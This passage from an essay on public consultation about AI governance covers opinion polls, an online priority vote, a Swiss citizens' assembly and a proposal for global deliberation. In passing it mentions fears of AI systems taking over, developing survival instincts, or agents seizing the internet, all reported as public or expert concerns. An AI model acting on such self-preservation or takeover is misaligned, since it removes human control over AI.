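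In an earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, the share of respondents who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, though half still preferred limits.

Losing a lead to China is a rather distant harm, though, and many voters might never notice it in their own lives. None of these questions asked how many years of slower medical research people would accept, or how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Jones's and Bostrom's models depend on these quantities. A pollster could ask whether people would accept a five-year delay in new medicines to reduce the risk of extinction from 3 percent to 2 percent, then vary the numbers to find where they stop agreeing. Many people would find the question hard, but a government that imposed a long pause would be deciding it for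 them.

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and each time between 59 and 78 percent of respondents supported it. A legislator can be fairly confident that Americans want more oversight, but much less sure how far they would go. Only 55 percent supported international coordination on standards and 26 percent opposed it, which should worry anyone counting on a treaty.

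### An online vote on priorities

Surveys mostly record what people think before they have discussed a subject. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, also tried to let people shape the questions. In June 2023 it recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the national population by age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a website where participants were shown pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Participants could also add their own statements, and they wrote 44 of the 136. The organisers had written the other 92. The winning statement was that people should fully understand AI and not rely too much on something they don't understand. The runner-up was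 that AI should be regulated enough to make it good for society.

The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, followed by misuse and then by the accuracy and reliability of AI. "Advanced AI", which included systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth. Some people who want oversight may be asking for protection against a takeover, as an advocate might argue, but others may just want somebody to check whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

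Participants couldn't vote for the most drastic remedy, stopping AI altogether, because the organisers removed statements they couldn't act on. Their example was a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The rule made sense for their purpose, since they wanted results that companies could use to test their models. But the result isn't evidence that participants would have rejected a halt, because they never had the chance to vote on one.

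Six participants, whom the organisers had picked from the first people to volunteer, later discussed their concerns with OpenAI. One feared that governments and others would come to rely on AI for their decisions until people "lose control over our life". OpenAI agreed on the need to test for over-reliance more thoroughly and promised to support research in line with the recommendations. It didn't name any product or policy it would change.

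### Four days in Lausanne

The Swiss assembly gave people more time. Its organisers, the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by lot, weighting the draw to balance age, sex, education, region and political views.

The participants met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day they learned about AI and agreed on rules for their discussions. They then chose five main issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, help for workers changing careers, labels for work made by humans and stronger action against cybercrime.

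Extinction was not one of the five issues. Participants did want to limit how far AI can make decisions by itself, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". They also wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI.

The earlier questionnaire had similar results. Sixty-three percent of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but larger shares were that concerned about hacking and other malicious uses (81 percent), fake content (77 percent) and privacy (65 percent).

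The assembly could not make anyone adopt its proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* calls the final report "a compass for policymakers and civil society alike".

Forty people are also too few to measure what a population thinks. Even if the draw were random and 60 percent of the panel backed a proposal, support among the whole population could easily be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent. People with four free days are also not typical. About 11 percent of the questionnaire's respondents placed themselves well to the right politically, but only 7 percent of the volunteers did. The weighted draw raised their share to 8 percent of the panel, or three people.

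Whoever runs a panel can influence it as well. An AI research centre hosted the Swiss assembly, and one of the assembly's proposals was long-term funding for research. The host may not have influenced that proposal, since Swiss people trust universities far more than technology companies, but a critic would be right to ask who briefed the participants and what the briefings left out.

A panel can still show what ordinary people propose once they have had time to learn and argue. Different organisers could put the same question to panels in Lausanne, Nairobi and Ohio, each with its own experts, to see how much the organisers affect the results. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a similar design, in which local partners hold discussions within a common framework and a global report combines the results. Participants can also sometimes go beyond the organisers' agenda.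 In the 2023 online vote, they wrote all five of the most popular statements.

### Consulting the world before it is too late

Even a perfect Swiss panel couldn't consent for Kenyans. The all-affected principle would include them, but no existing procedure lets the whole world decide together. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed one in the magazine Noema. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, would prefer to hold meetings in as many countries as possible and finish with a global citizens' assembly. But that would take several years, and she thinks there may not be time. She therefore suggests three stages:

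1. Within months, the big AI companies' chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models then turn the answers into a draft.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems running the discussions.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, lead up to a global assembly that can approve, amend or replace the draft.

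The technology for the chatbot interviews exists. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week. But Landemore concedes that a document based on answers from a possibly unrepresentative part of humanity would have "limited legitimacy".

The American survey suggests that chatbot users might not be representative of the public. Bryson Gillette found that 27 percent of those who opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions had never used AI tools. Opponents who had never used them make up about 17 percent of all adults. Of those who supported building it, 42 percent used AI every day. A consultation run through chatbots would therefore reach supporters easily and miss many opponents.

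The models might also distort the answers. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found the output of leading models often reflects more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries in the comparison. In some cases, the values were more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. She would use several models, so that people could see where the answers differed, and report the results by region. This would help, but a few companies would still control all the models, and only 10 percent of the Swiss respondents had much trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

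Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions also had flawed origins, since men wrote them without women, but later generations corrected them instead of throwing them away. This defence relies on people being able to amend a draft later, so it works poorly for a decision that nobody can reverse.

Her document wouldn't be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners often cite. But she expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. Those losses would put real pressure on a government on the basis of a consultation that had reached only some of its people. That pressure would be easier to justify after the assemblies and referendums than after the chatbot interviews.

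Even a few months of consultation may be too long for someone who shares Amodei's fear that a group of AI agents could take over the internet within a year. Companies would also keep building during the consultation, which could leave the public with nothing to decide. The advocates are partly to blame for the hurry, because many of those Bliss met were wary of seeking mass support, but that doesn't make the danger more distant.

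A legislature could deal with this by ordering a short halt that ends automatically unless it votes to renew it, and consulting people during the halt. The woman with two years left would still lose time she can't spare, but only months, and somebody could ask her opinion before the halt was extended. The Swiss organisers published their report within four months of the assembly's first meeting, so several countries could have held similar panels in the six months that the 2023 letter asked for.
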